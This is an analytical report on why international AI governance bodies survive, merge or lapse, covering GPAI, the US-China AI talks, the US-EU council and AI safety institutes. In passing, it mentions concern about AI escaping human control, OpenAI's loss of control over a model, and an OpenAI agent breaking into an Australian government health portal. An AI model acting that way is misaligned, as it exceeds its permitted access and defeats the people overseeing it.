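Canada proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and France took up the idea. Every G7 country except the United States supported it. The United States agreed to support it in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) adds that the first Trump administration insisted on a new name because the original one recalled the climate panel. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*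 (2026).

The founders placed GPAI's secretariat at the OECD in Paris but kept most of the substantive work for themselves. Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, organised the expert groups, which studied subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Other members had little say and came to see GPAI as a Franco-Canadian project.

This structure also made it hard to fund. Governments can easily contribute to an international organisation, but they find it nearly impossible to fund a centre that belongs to another government. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The secretariat never had a secure income, and its staff changed often. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. By 2024 members were contributing €54,000 each, or about €1.6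 million in total if all 29 paid. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because Canada, France and later Japan paid for their own centres.

Members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts joined because they expected to recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries wanted policy to stay with officials at bodies like the OECD and the European Commission, and GPAI to build practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced few useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD did much of the practical work itself. It agreed on a definition of AI, devised a way to classify AI systems, and began to track incidents.

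GPAI and the OECD did similar work for mostly the same governments. All but six of GPAI's member countries already belonged to the OECD, so most members were supporting two sets of meetings and two groups of experts. Reinsberg's link between overlap and survival did not hold for GPAI, because the OECD took it over.

GPAI had to decide its future because the agreement under which the OECD hosted its secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and negotiations for a new one failed. Members extended the old agreement by six months, and a working group drew up two options: keep GPAI as it was but move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. The executive council chose the merger in March 2024. According to the concept note from GPAI (2024), the council approved the final text on 26 June, four days before the hosting agreement expired, and gave ministers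 two days to comment, with silence counting as consent.

GPAI probably ended because of weak funding and duplication, with the expiry date of its contract as the trigger. The loss of a sponsor cannot explain it, because Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, the two leaders behind GPAI, were both still in office. A lack of interest among governments cannot explain it either, since membership had nearly doubled in four years. Without a contract to renew, a body with the same faults might have continued for years as what Gray would probably have called a zombie.

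The merger solved the funding problem for most members. The OECD's core budget now pays for the secretariat, and members outside the OECD owe €20,000 a year. The six such countries would together contribute only €120,000 a year, so the richer governments carry nearly all the cost. Those six had reason to fear becoming second-class members, and one of them, India, held the chair. The note promises several times that all members will be on an "equal footing" and says the OECD was arranging for their citizens to be eligible for secretariat jobs.

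On the scale of outcomes in the first section, GPAI counts as absorbed rather than dissolved, because much of it survived the merger. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the combined partnership when it announced the merger. The Montreal, Paris and Tokyo centres kept their national funding and gained seats on a steering group. Ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs, according to GPAI (2026).

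The experts lost some freedom. Anything they publish under the GPAI name now needs the approval of the plenary, the members' main working body, which decides by consensus, so a report that embarrassed one government would be hard to get approved. They can run other projects under a related brand, but members first get three weeks to comment.

The Network is less likely to end this way because it has no shared fees or hosting agreement. Its institutes also run tests on their own computers, a service the OECD does not offer. But Britain and Singapore do a large part of the Network's work, as Canada and France did in GPAI. If the other institutes come to see it as a British and Singaporean project, they could lose interest in the same way, and there would be no contract deadline to force anyone to deal with it.

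### Talks that lapsed and came back

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans wanted to discuss the danger of AI escaping human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated this as a theoretical matter and turned to American export controls on advanced technology (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

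The two presidents still reached a narrow agreement in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The dialogue did not have a second round. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue it but found little interest.

Several explanations fit the lapse. Each side had wanted to discuss something different at Geneva, the American sponsor was about to leave office, and the next administration preferred fewer limits on AI. The change of president probably mattered more than the bad first meeting, since the same governments found a subject they could agree on in Peru six months later.

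Interest returned in the spring of 2026, apparently because of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model worried both Washington and Beijing. A model that can break into banks and government databases threatens either country, whoever uses it, so it gave them a more concrete subject than runaway AI had been in Geneva. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would also help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

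The new round took place on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then visited Washington, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two sides had agreed to set up a regular dialogue, with a channel for incidents and another round in November.

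The 2026 US-China talks on AI may be new talks rather than a continuation of the 2024 ones. Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks, but the 2026 talks are part of the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the September meeting the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The link to trade could help, because trade officials meet often and both governments want something from the negotiations. It could also do harm if a dispute over tariffs or chips halts the whole agenda.

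US-China talks on AI have moved closer to the work of the AI safety institutes. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks mentions this.

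The Taiwanese news site UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is unclear whether that meeting took place. Even if it did, the record so far consists of one failed meeting, a gap of 28 months and a few months of renewed contact. How officials use the incident channel will be a better test of the talks than whether they meet on schedule. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a system in the other and officials use the channel within hours, the talks will have produced something that works.

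Because the dialogue has only two members, it stops as soon as either government loses interest, whereas the Network and the summits could go on without the United States. The two-country format also explains why the dialogue was easy to revive, since two leaders could restart it at a single meeting without consulting other members.

### A council that nobody closed

The United States and the European Union set up the Trade and Technology Council at a summit in Brussels on 15 June 2021, to coordinate their policies on trade, technology and the economy. AI was one subject among many. Ministers and European commissioners met six times, starting in Pittsburgh that September. The last meeting was in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, as the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) records.

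Both sides had elections that year and planned a pause. The Commission said the two sides would reflect on lessons and "possible ways forward", in a statement quoted by Eunews, but did not say whether there would be a seventh meeting. The European Commission's *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation* (2024) reports that senior officials met on 16 September 2024 to review progress. That appears to be the council's last meeting of any kind. With no known activity for more than two years and no known decision to dissolve it, the council counts as dormant.

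The elections themselves are a poor explanation, because the September meeting shows that officials kept working through the European one and up to the last weeks of the American campaign. The silence began when Trump won. Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president, so the council had lost only one of its two sponsors, but it needed both. There is no evidence of which side let the council lapse. Evidence that Europe proposed a seventh meeting and the United States refused would settle the question.

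The council also had few achievements that a new administration would have wanted to keep. *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that the council had mostly failed to produce major results and that its main value was the contact it created between officials in Washington and Brussels. Such contact is useful to the officials involved, but a new team brings its own contacts and may see little value in the old ones.

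The work on AI had two results in Leuven. The first was a set of shared definitions of AI terms, which AmCham EU's *The Trade and Technology Council's sixth ministerial meeting* (2024) lists among the outcomes. Officials can keep using these definitions without another meeting. The second was a plan for a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, according to Akin Gump's *The EU and US Agree to Increase Cooperation* (2024).

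Seven months later both offices joined the Network, where they have met ever since. Those meetings give them much of what the planned dialogue would have, although nobody seems to have formally transferred the task. A separate dialogue would have been harder to keep up than the Network's technical meetings, because the US centre has had instructions since 2025 to resist the kind of rules the AI Office enforces.

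The council's broad mandate did not protect it, although broad mandates seem to protect some older organisations. A single decision not to convene ministers stopped all its work, including work on AI that was not in dispute. The institutes, by contrast, run their own programmes and do not need a cabinet minister to attend.

### When is an ending a loss?

When large international organisations end, most pass something on to another body. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) traces what became of 26 major international organisations after they ended and gives each two scores from 0 to 3. The first score, for legal and institutional continuity, gives one point each for tasks, structure and legal documents that carried over to another body. The second, for assets, gives one point each for inherited property such as buildings or archives, a substantial share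 of the staff, and a full and automatic transfer.

Other institutions fully replaced nine of the 26 organisations and took over parts of another twelve. Only five were not replaced at all, including the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, which ended along with Soviet power. In most of the five, a dominant member had weakened or the organisation had depended heavily on one. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that governments usually still want to cooperate on a subject after they give up on a particular organisation.

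The result is encouraging, but the scores measure whether work continued, not how much of it did. The International Refugee Organization counts as one of the 21 whose work continued, because the UN High Commissioner for Refugees took over its case files and some of its tasks. But the new office began with a budget of $300,000, compared with about $156 million for its predecessor, so the change was a loss for refugees living in camps in 1952, whatever happened later.

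The scores also omit gaps in time. The International Institute of Agriculture, which collected farming statistics in Rome, stopped work in about 1939. The organisation that took over its functions was founded during the war and moved to Rome only in 1951. Governments may also take only the parts they like. The European Union took over two agencies from the Western European Union, a defence organisation that closed in 2011, but only three of its officials moved into the EU's new security structures.

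The study covers large formal organisations, so its scale fits the four cases here only loosely. Informal bodies have no buildings or pensioned staff to pass on, so a zero for assets means little. The first score is more useful. GPAI would get all three points, since its tasks, structure and name continue under an agreed text. Its members lost little except the experts' independence, and they now pay less. The nuclear summits would get a point for tasks, and perhaps another for the documents that name the five receiving bodies. No action plan could transfer the pressure on a president who has to announce something in front of fifty other leaders.

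When the US–China talks lapsed, the two governments mainly lost time, because the Geneva talks had not produced an incident channel. After Mythos alarmed both governments in April 2026, they had to begin by discussing whether to have one. The loss of the Trade and Technology Council is the hardest to judge. It is small for AI safety, because the council's AI definitions still exist and its two AI offices still meet, but it may be much larger for trade officials who relied on the council to settle disputes early.

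By the same reasoning, little would be lost immediately if the Network lapsed. The institutes would mainly lose the chance to run the same test together. No other body offers them that chance, and they have not publicly used it since July 2025.

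## Which explanations fit all the cases, and what can so few cases show?

There are nine cases to compare: the four arrangements that stopped, lapsed or merged, and five bodies that are still running. In the table, "founding sponsor" means the government or leader that set up the body.

| Case | Outcome | Permanent staff | Legal basis | Running cost | Mandate change | Founding sponsor | US support | Rival forums |
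|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Active, changed mandate | About 100 | Ministers' decision | About $80m a year | Narrowed to security | Lost office in 2024 | Interrupted in autumn 2026 | Other public bodies, US non-profits |
| US centre | Active, changed mandate | Perhaps 30 | Executive decision | $10m a year, plus a loan | Safety to standards and security | Left office in 2025 | Kept, but on the margins | NSA, White House task force, private evaluators |
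| EU AI Office | Active, original mandate | Yes | EU law | €46.5m to set up | None known | Still in office | Opposes such rules | None with the same powers |
| AI summits | Active, changed mandate | None | None | About 6m francs for Geneva | Safety to adoption | Lost office in 2024 | Refused the Paris text, signed in Delhi | UN Dialogue, G20, China's new organisation |
| The Network | Active, changed mandate | None | Mission statement | Members' staff time | Safety to measurement | Left office in 2025 | Member, no longer leads | None for joint tests |
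| Nuclear Security Summits | Dissolved | None | None | Hosts paid | None | In office to the end | Full | IAEA, UN, Interpol |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Absorbed | Secretariat and research centres | Hosting agreement | About €1.6m a year, plus the centres | None before the merger | In office to the end | Qualified | OECD |
| US–China talks | Dormant, then active | None | Leaders' agreement | Officials' time | Runaway AI to incident reports | Biden left, Xi stayed | Lost, then regained | Trade talks |
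| US–EU council | Dormant | No joint staff | Summit agreement | Officials' time | None | Biden left, the Commission stayed | Lost | The Network, for AI |

The British staff figure comes from The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The American figure is an estimate based on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts the UK institute's staff at more than three times the US centre's. Transformer also reports that a government technology fund lent the centre $10 million over two years, which gave it about $15 million in 2026.

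None of the seven explanations below fits all nine cases. The table also shows that a body's lifespan doesn't match its founder's time in office. The nuclear summits and GPAI ended while their founders were still in power, and most of the surviving bodies have outlived the governments that started them.

### Staff and budget

If staff and money keep a body going, well-funded offices should outlast arrangements without employees. The UK institute fits this explanation best. According to The Indian Express, in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety tests, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. Few governments would willingly give up an office that can get such access and report so quickly.

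GPAI is the worst fit for the explanation that staff help a body last. It had a secretariat and research centres but was still absorbed into the OECD, while the summits have no staff and already have a host for 2028. GPAI is a weak test, though, because its members' fees of about €1.6 million a year would hardly have paid for 50 employees, the level above which older organisations rarely ceased to exist.

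The closest rival to the idea that staff help a body last is that governments give staff to the bodies they already want to keep. In Britain the order of events supports the rival explanation, since most of the budget growth seems to have come after Labour ministers decided to keep the institute. It would be evidence that staff matter if a government ordered a closure and then backed down because the employees, or the people who used their work, fought back, but no AI body has been through this yet.

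### Legal basis

A body that rests on a law should be harder to close than one that rests on a minister's decision. The EU's AI Office fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because no hostile government has tried to close it. The British and American institutes fit worst, because both have lasted without a statute of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of its ministry, so it is only a part of that ministry, and the American institute has survived for more than two years while attempts to pass a statute for it have failed.

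Legislatures tend to protect offices they already like, so political support may explain both why a body has a statute and why it lasts. Separating the statute's effect from that of political support would require a case in which a serious attempt to close a body failed on legal grounds. The United States may soon have a case close to this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the next House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If that Congress gives the centre a statute and the White House then tries to hollow out the centre, the outcome will show how much protection the statute provides.

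Even with a statute, the centre might not stay in NIST. The House bill orders a study of moving it out, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State.

### Low cost

If cost explains which bodies last, cheap ones should survive because nobody gains much by closing them, and a body's most expensive activities should stop first. The Network fits this explanation well, since its meetings continued after its joint tests stopped. The US–EU council and the US–China talks fit badly, because both stopped even though they cost little more than officials' time and travel. The UK institute has done better than most, although it is the most expensive of the nine cases for which there is a yearly figure.

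Low cost and an adaptable mandate are hard to tell apart as explanations, because both make it easy for a new government to keep a body it inherits. Budget papers could show which one explains why the US centre survived in 2025. Officials may have considered closing it and decided that $10 million was too little to bother about, which would point to cost, or they may have kept it because they had a new use for it, which would point to the mandate.

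### An adaptable mandate

A new government should be less inclined to close a body if it can give that body a new purpose without long negotiations. At first sight, the table strongly supports this. Four of the five bodies that never stopped have changed their mandates, while the nuclear summits, GPAI and the US–EU council ended or went dormant without changing theirs.

Part of this pattern arises because bodies that last longer have more chances to change their mandates. Crediting those changes with a body's survival would be like comparing patients who received a drug in their third year of illness with patients who died in the first, and crediting the drug with the difference. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because the nuclear summits lasted six years and GPAI four, which was long enough to change their mandates.

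The US centre fits the adaptability explanation best and the US–EU council fits it worst. The Trump administration inherited both from Biden in January 2025. Neither had a statute or a treaty, and the administration could easily have redirected either, though the council would have needed the EU's agreement. It rewrote the centre's mandate and let the council lapse. Both bodies were adaptable, so adaptability cannot explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the administration had a use for an office that tests models for security risks and less use for regular meetings with European commissioners.

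### The prestige of hosting

The prestige of hosting can explain only the bodies that have hosts. If it matters, a summit series should continue for as long as governments compete to host it. The AI summits fit this pattern, with Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates in line to host. The nuclear summits count against this explanation, because they ended when their founder was about to leave office, even though they brought some fifty governments to the host's city.

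A host may want influence over the agenda more than prestige, but most hosts get both. A list of the governments that asked for a summit and did not get one would help show which they wanted, especially if it included the terms they offered. If a committee of other countries controlled the agenda, a government that wanted prestige would probably still bid, but one that wanted influence would lose interest.

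### The interests of the most powerful member

According to this explanation, a body does well while the United States wants it and fades when the United States does not. The US–China talks fit best, since they stopped when a new administration showed little interest and resumed when that administration became alarmed. But China became alarmed as well, so American interest was not the only thing that changed. The AI summits fit worst, since they continued after the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and Switzerland had offered to host a summit before the United States signed the next statement.

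This explanation is also the easiest to fit to any outcome. According to Transformer, the US centre is not under threat, but the White House has sidelined it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls on them in June 2026, yet its results had little influence on the decision. A defender of the explanation could say that Washington wanted the centre enough to keep it if it survives, or point to the sidelining if it closes. To avoid this, a researcher would have to choose a measure of American interest, such as the rank of the officials sent to meetings or the money in the president's budget request, before knowing the outcome.

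The rival explanation is that bodies last when they are useful to their members in general. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that statistics on whole populations of organisations can hardly separate this explanation from one based on the balance of power, because a war or a depression changes that balance and an organisation's usefulness at the same time.

### Incidents and new capabilities

Alarming events should bring a safety body money, attention and new tasks. The revival of the US–China talks after Mythos fits this prediction too. So does a remark by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, who told a hearing in July 2026 that OpenAI's loss of control over a model "underscores the urgency" of the US centre's mission, as FedScoop reports.

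The centre's experience in 2026 fits this explanation poorly. That year's alarms brought no rise in its regular allocation, and the government gave the new work to other bodies. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigned its section on releasing frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and listed NIST's director among those they should consult. In the autumn Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence and gave it 120 days to recommend what the government should do about advanced AI (TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes its remit).

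Incidents create demand for oversight, which a government can meet by strengthening an existing body or by setting up a competitor. The alarms of 2026 also came too late to explain why the institutes survived 2024 and 2025.

An incident can change what a powerful government wants, so this explanation overlaps with the previous one. Smaller countries can help separate the two. Australia announced a new AI safety institute and a partnership with the British one, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Some months later, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. If the Australian institute now gets more money while American policy stays the same, the incident is the better explanation.

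### Why did flexibility fail in one study and apparently work here?

Debre and Dijkstra expected flexible organisations to live longer and found no clear sign that they did. Yet flexibility seems to have helped the AI bodies, since most of them survived by changing their names and mandates. The findings may differ because the studies of treaties and the history of the AI bodies concern different kinds of flexibility. Or the AI bodies may count as survivors only because the definition of survival is too broad.

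There is a strong case that these are different kinds of flexibility. Debre and Dijkstra coded what a founding treaty allowed when governments agreed it, and they say they measured formal rules and left out informal practice. A withdrawal clause lets a dissatisfied member leave, which helps the member more than the organisation. An amendment clause gives governments a procedure for changing the treaty, but they still have to agree on the change, and some then need approval at home. Lutnick needed only a press statement to give the US centre a new assignment.

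Their examples suggest that the effect of staff size in their results may reflect practical flexibility. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its purpose, but its staff found it new work managing capital flows and lending to rich countries. Staff at the World Health Organization similarly gained a larger role through the SARS outbreak of 2002. If older organisations adapted mainly through capable employees, adaptability would appear in the statistics as an effect of staff size, and treaty clauses would seem to have no effect. The AI bodies would then differ from older organisations less in how much they adapt than in who makes the changes, since ministers and host governments changed the AI bodies' mandates.

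Whether a body survived also depends partly on how survival is defined. Debre and Dijkstra count replacements and mergers as failures, so the trade agreement GATT "failed" when it became the World Trade Organization. The International Bureau of Education can correctly be classed either way. Debre and Dijkstra list it as a failure because it joined UNESCO in 1969, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni presents it as a typical survivor of the Second World War.

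The US centre would probably pass the stricter test. It stayed in the same agency and kept testing models under voluntary agreements. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called it a "new body" in June 2025 but said its main role was more or less the same. The Network also passes, with the same ten members and much of the same technical work.

The summits are the doubtful case because their subject, size and guest list have all changed. Britain founded them to discuss the control of advanced AI and has since taken that subject to the G20. If a series counts as surviving whatever it turns into, the claim that changing its mandate saves it becomes true by definition.

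The puzzle has two answers. The US centre and the Network had a kind of flexibility that the study of treaties did not measure. The summits count as having survived largely because the definition of survival is generous.

### How much do three years without a closure prove?

By December 2026 the British and American institutes and the summit series had each lasted just over three years, the Japanese institute and the EU's AI Office nearly three, and Singapore's institute about two and a half. The Network had lasted two years, as had the Australian, Canadian, French, Kenyan and South Korean offices that joined it at its launch. Together these twelve bodies had accumulated about 30 body-years (a body-year is one body existing for one year), and no government had dissolved any of them.

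Suppose that every body has the same chance p of closing in any year, and that each one's fate is independent of the others'. The chance of seeing no closure in N body-years is then

(1 − p)^N

The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make such a clean record very unlikely. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 30 body-years, the limit is about 10% a year.

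| True yearly rate of closure | Chance of no closure in 30 body-years |
|---|---|
| 0.7% (the average for older formal organisations) | 81% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

The record fits well with AI bodies being as durable as older organisations, and fits acceptably with their closing seven times as often. Lowering the upper limit on the yearly closure rate to 0.7% would take about 430 body-years, so the same twelve bodies would all have to survive until about 2060.

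### Shared shocks

Even 10% implies too much confidence, because the twelve bodies are not independent. On 14 November 1936, Germany withdrew from the agreements behind four European river commissions, for the Danube, Elbe, Oder and Rhine. Three of the four never met again. These count as three endings in a dataset, although all three followed from the same decision.

The AI bodies are linked at least as closely. Nearly all of them began within about a year, during the same wave of concern. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that other countries often set up their institutes with British help. Most of the institutes rely on American companies for the newest models, so an instruction like the one the White House gave in September 2026 could cut off several of them in a day if it applied to more countries.

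In the extreme case, all twelve bodies would last or lapse together, leaving only about three independent observations, one for each year since Bletchley. The exact formula then gives an upper limit of 63% a year (the shortcut 3/N is inaccurate for numbers this small). If the bodies formed three groups, each with a shared fate, there would be eight or nine observations and a limit of around 30%. Nobody knows how closely the bodies' fates are tied, but any link between them raises the limit above 10%.

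The upper limit also depends on what counts as an ending. If a stricter coder decided that the US Safety Institute ended in June 2025 and a successor replaced it, the record would contain one ending, and the limit would rise to about 16% even assuming full independence.

### The lives that have not finished

All twelve bodies still exist, so their full lifespans are unknown (right-censored). Survival analysis can include such cases, but it also needs some bodies that have ended. Since none has, it cannot estimate whether staff, money or a statute lowers the risk that a body lapses, because there is no difference in outcomes to explain.

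The record also covers only the early years of the AI bodies. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, 12 of the 60 organisations with majority voting died, after an average of 15 years. They call this a relatively short life, but the oldest AI body has existed for only a fifth of that time.

### Too many explanations for nine cases

Seven features that a body either has or lacks can combine in 128 ways, but there are only nine cases. Many of the features also occur together. The US–China talks and the US–EU council each had two members, no shared staff and an American sponsor who left in January 2025. Any of these could have stopped them, and the comparison cannot show which one did.

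More cases would help only if researchers chose them fairly. The four arrangements that stopped or merged lasted roughly 14 years in total. Adding them to the 30 body-years gives 4 endings in 44 body-years, or about 9% a year. That figure is worthless as an estimate because those four were chosen for having stopped, and the rate depends heavily on how many such cases are included. A usable estimate would need a list of every comparable body that governments founded in, say, 2010–2024, compiled without regard to whether they lasted.

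Eilstrup-Sangiovanni chose her detailed cases to include both endings that her statistics predicted and endings that they did not. The unexpected cases are often more useful for testing an explanation. Among the AI bodies, the US centre is an unlikely survivor, with little money, no statute and a new president who had revoked the order behind much of its work. GPAI's end was unexpected because it had more members than ever and both its founders were in office. An explanation that fits these two cases has stronger support than one that fits only the UK institute.

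### Official reasons

Governments explain their decisions in ways that make themselves look good. When Germany left the river commissions in 1936, it complained that the victors of the First World War had dictated the rules. When it declared the Danube commission dissolved in 1940, it remarked that the Allies had lost a valuable source of information about the region's economy. The later statement is probably closer to a motive, because it admits an advantage to Germany instead of appealing to fairness.

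The same caution applies to the announcement that Britain had regained access to new American models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October 2026 that the institute was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is a Google model, and the reports of the White House request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show that the institute had regained any access. The tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models the following month are much better evidence.

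Statements that embarrass the speaker deserve more trust. In its September letter, for example, the institute admitted that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1, though it softened even this admission by adding that no organisation outside the United States had access.

### Following one decision through the documents

When there are too few cases for statistics, a researcher can study one decision closely. They can list the possible causes, work out what evidence each would have left in the records, and check the dates, since a cause has to come before its effect. A good explanation should also account for details that other explanations cannot.

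Power explains the end of the Danube commission, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes it, better than a loss of usefulness does. Britain, France and the United States tried to revive the commission in 1948, which nobody would have done if it had simply stopped being useful, but the Soviet Union blocked them. The Rhine commission also went through the Second World War, but it stayed in territory that the Western Allies controlled, and it still meets. Both commissions had strong central powers, so their design does not explain why only one survived.

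The White House's decision in October 2026 to let British testers have new models again would suit the same treatment. Four causes are plausible, and each would leave a different trail:

- If British lobbying worked, there should be a message from London, followed by American emails that discuss it.
- If the companies pressed for the change, OpenAI or Anthropic should have written to the National Cyber Director's office before the withdrawal.
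- If American testers had simply finished, their reports on the models should carry earlier dates than the withdrawal, and nobody need have argued about Britain at all.
- If the administration had changed its mind about foreign testing in general, other allies' institutes should have received the same news at about the same time.

Several of these explanations could be true together, and the files might show that officials disagreed about their own reasons. Tracing one decision also cannot show how often similar decisions go the other way, but it can rule out a cause. If the White House drafted the withdrawal before any British minister raised the matter, lobbying did not cause it.
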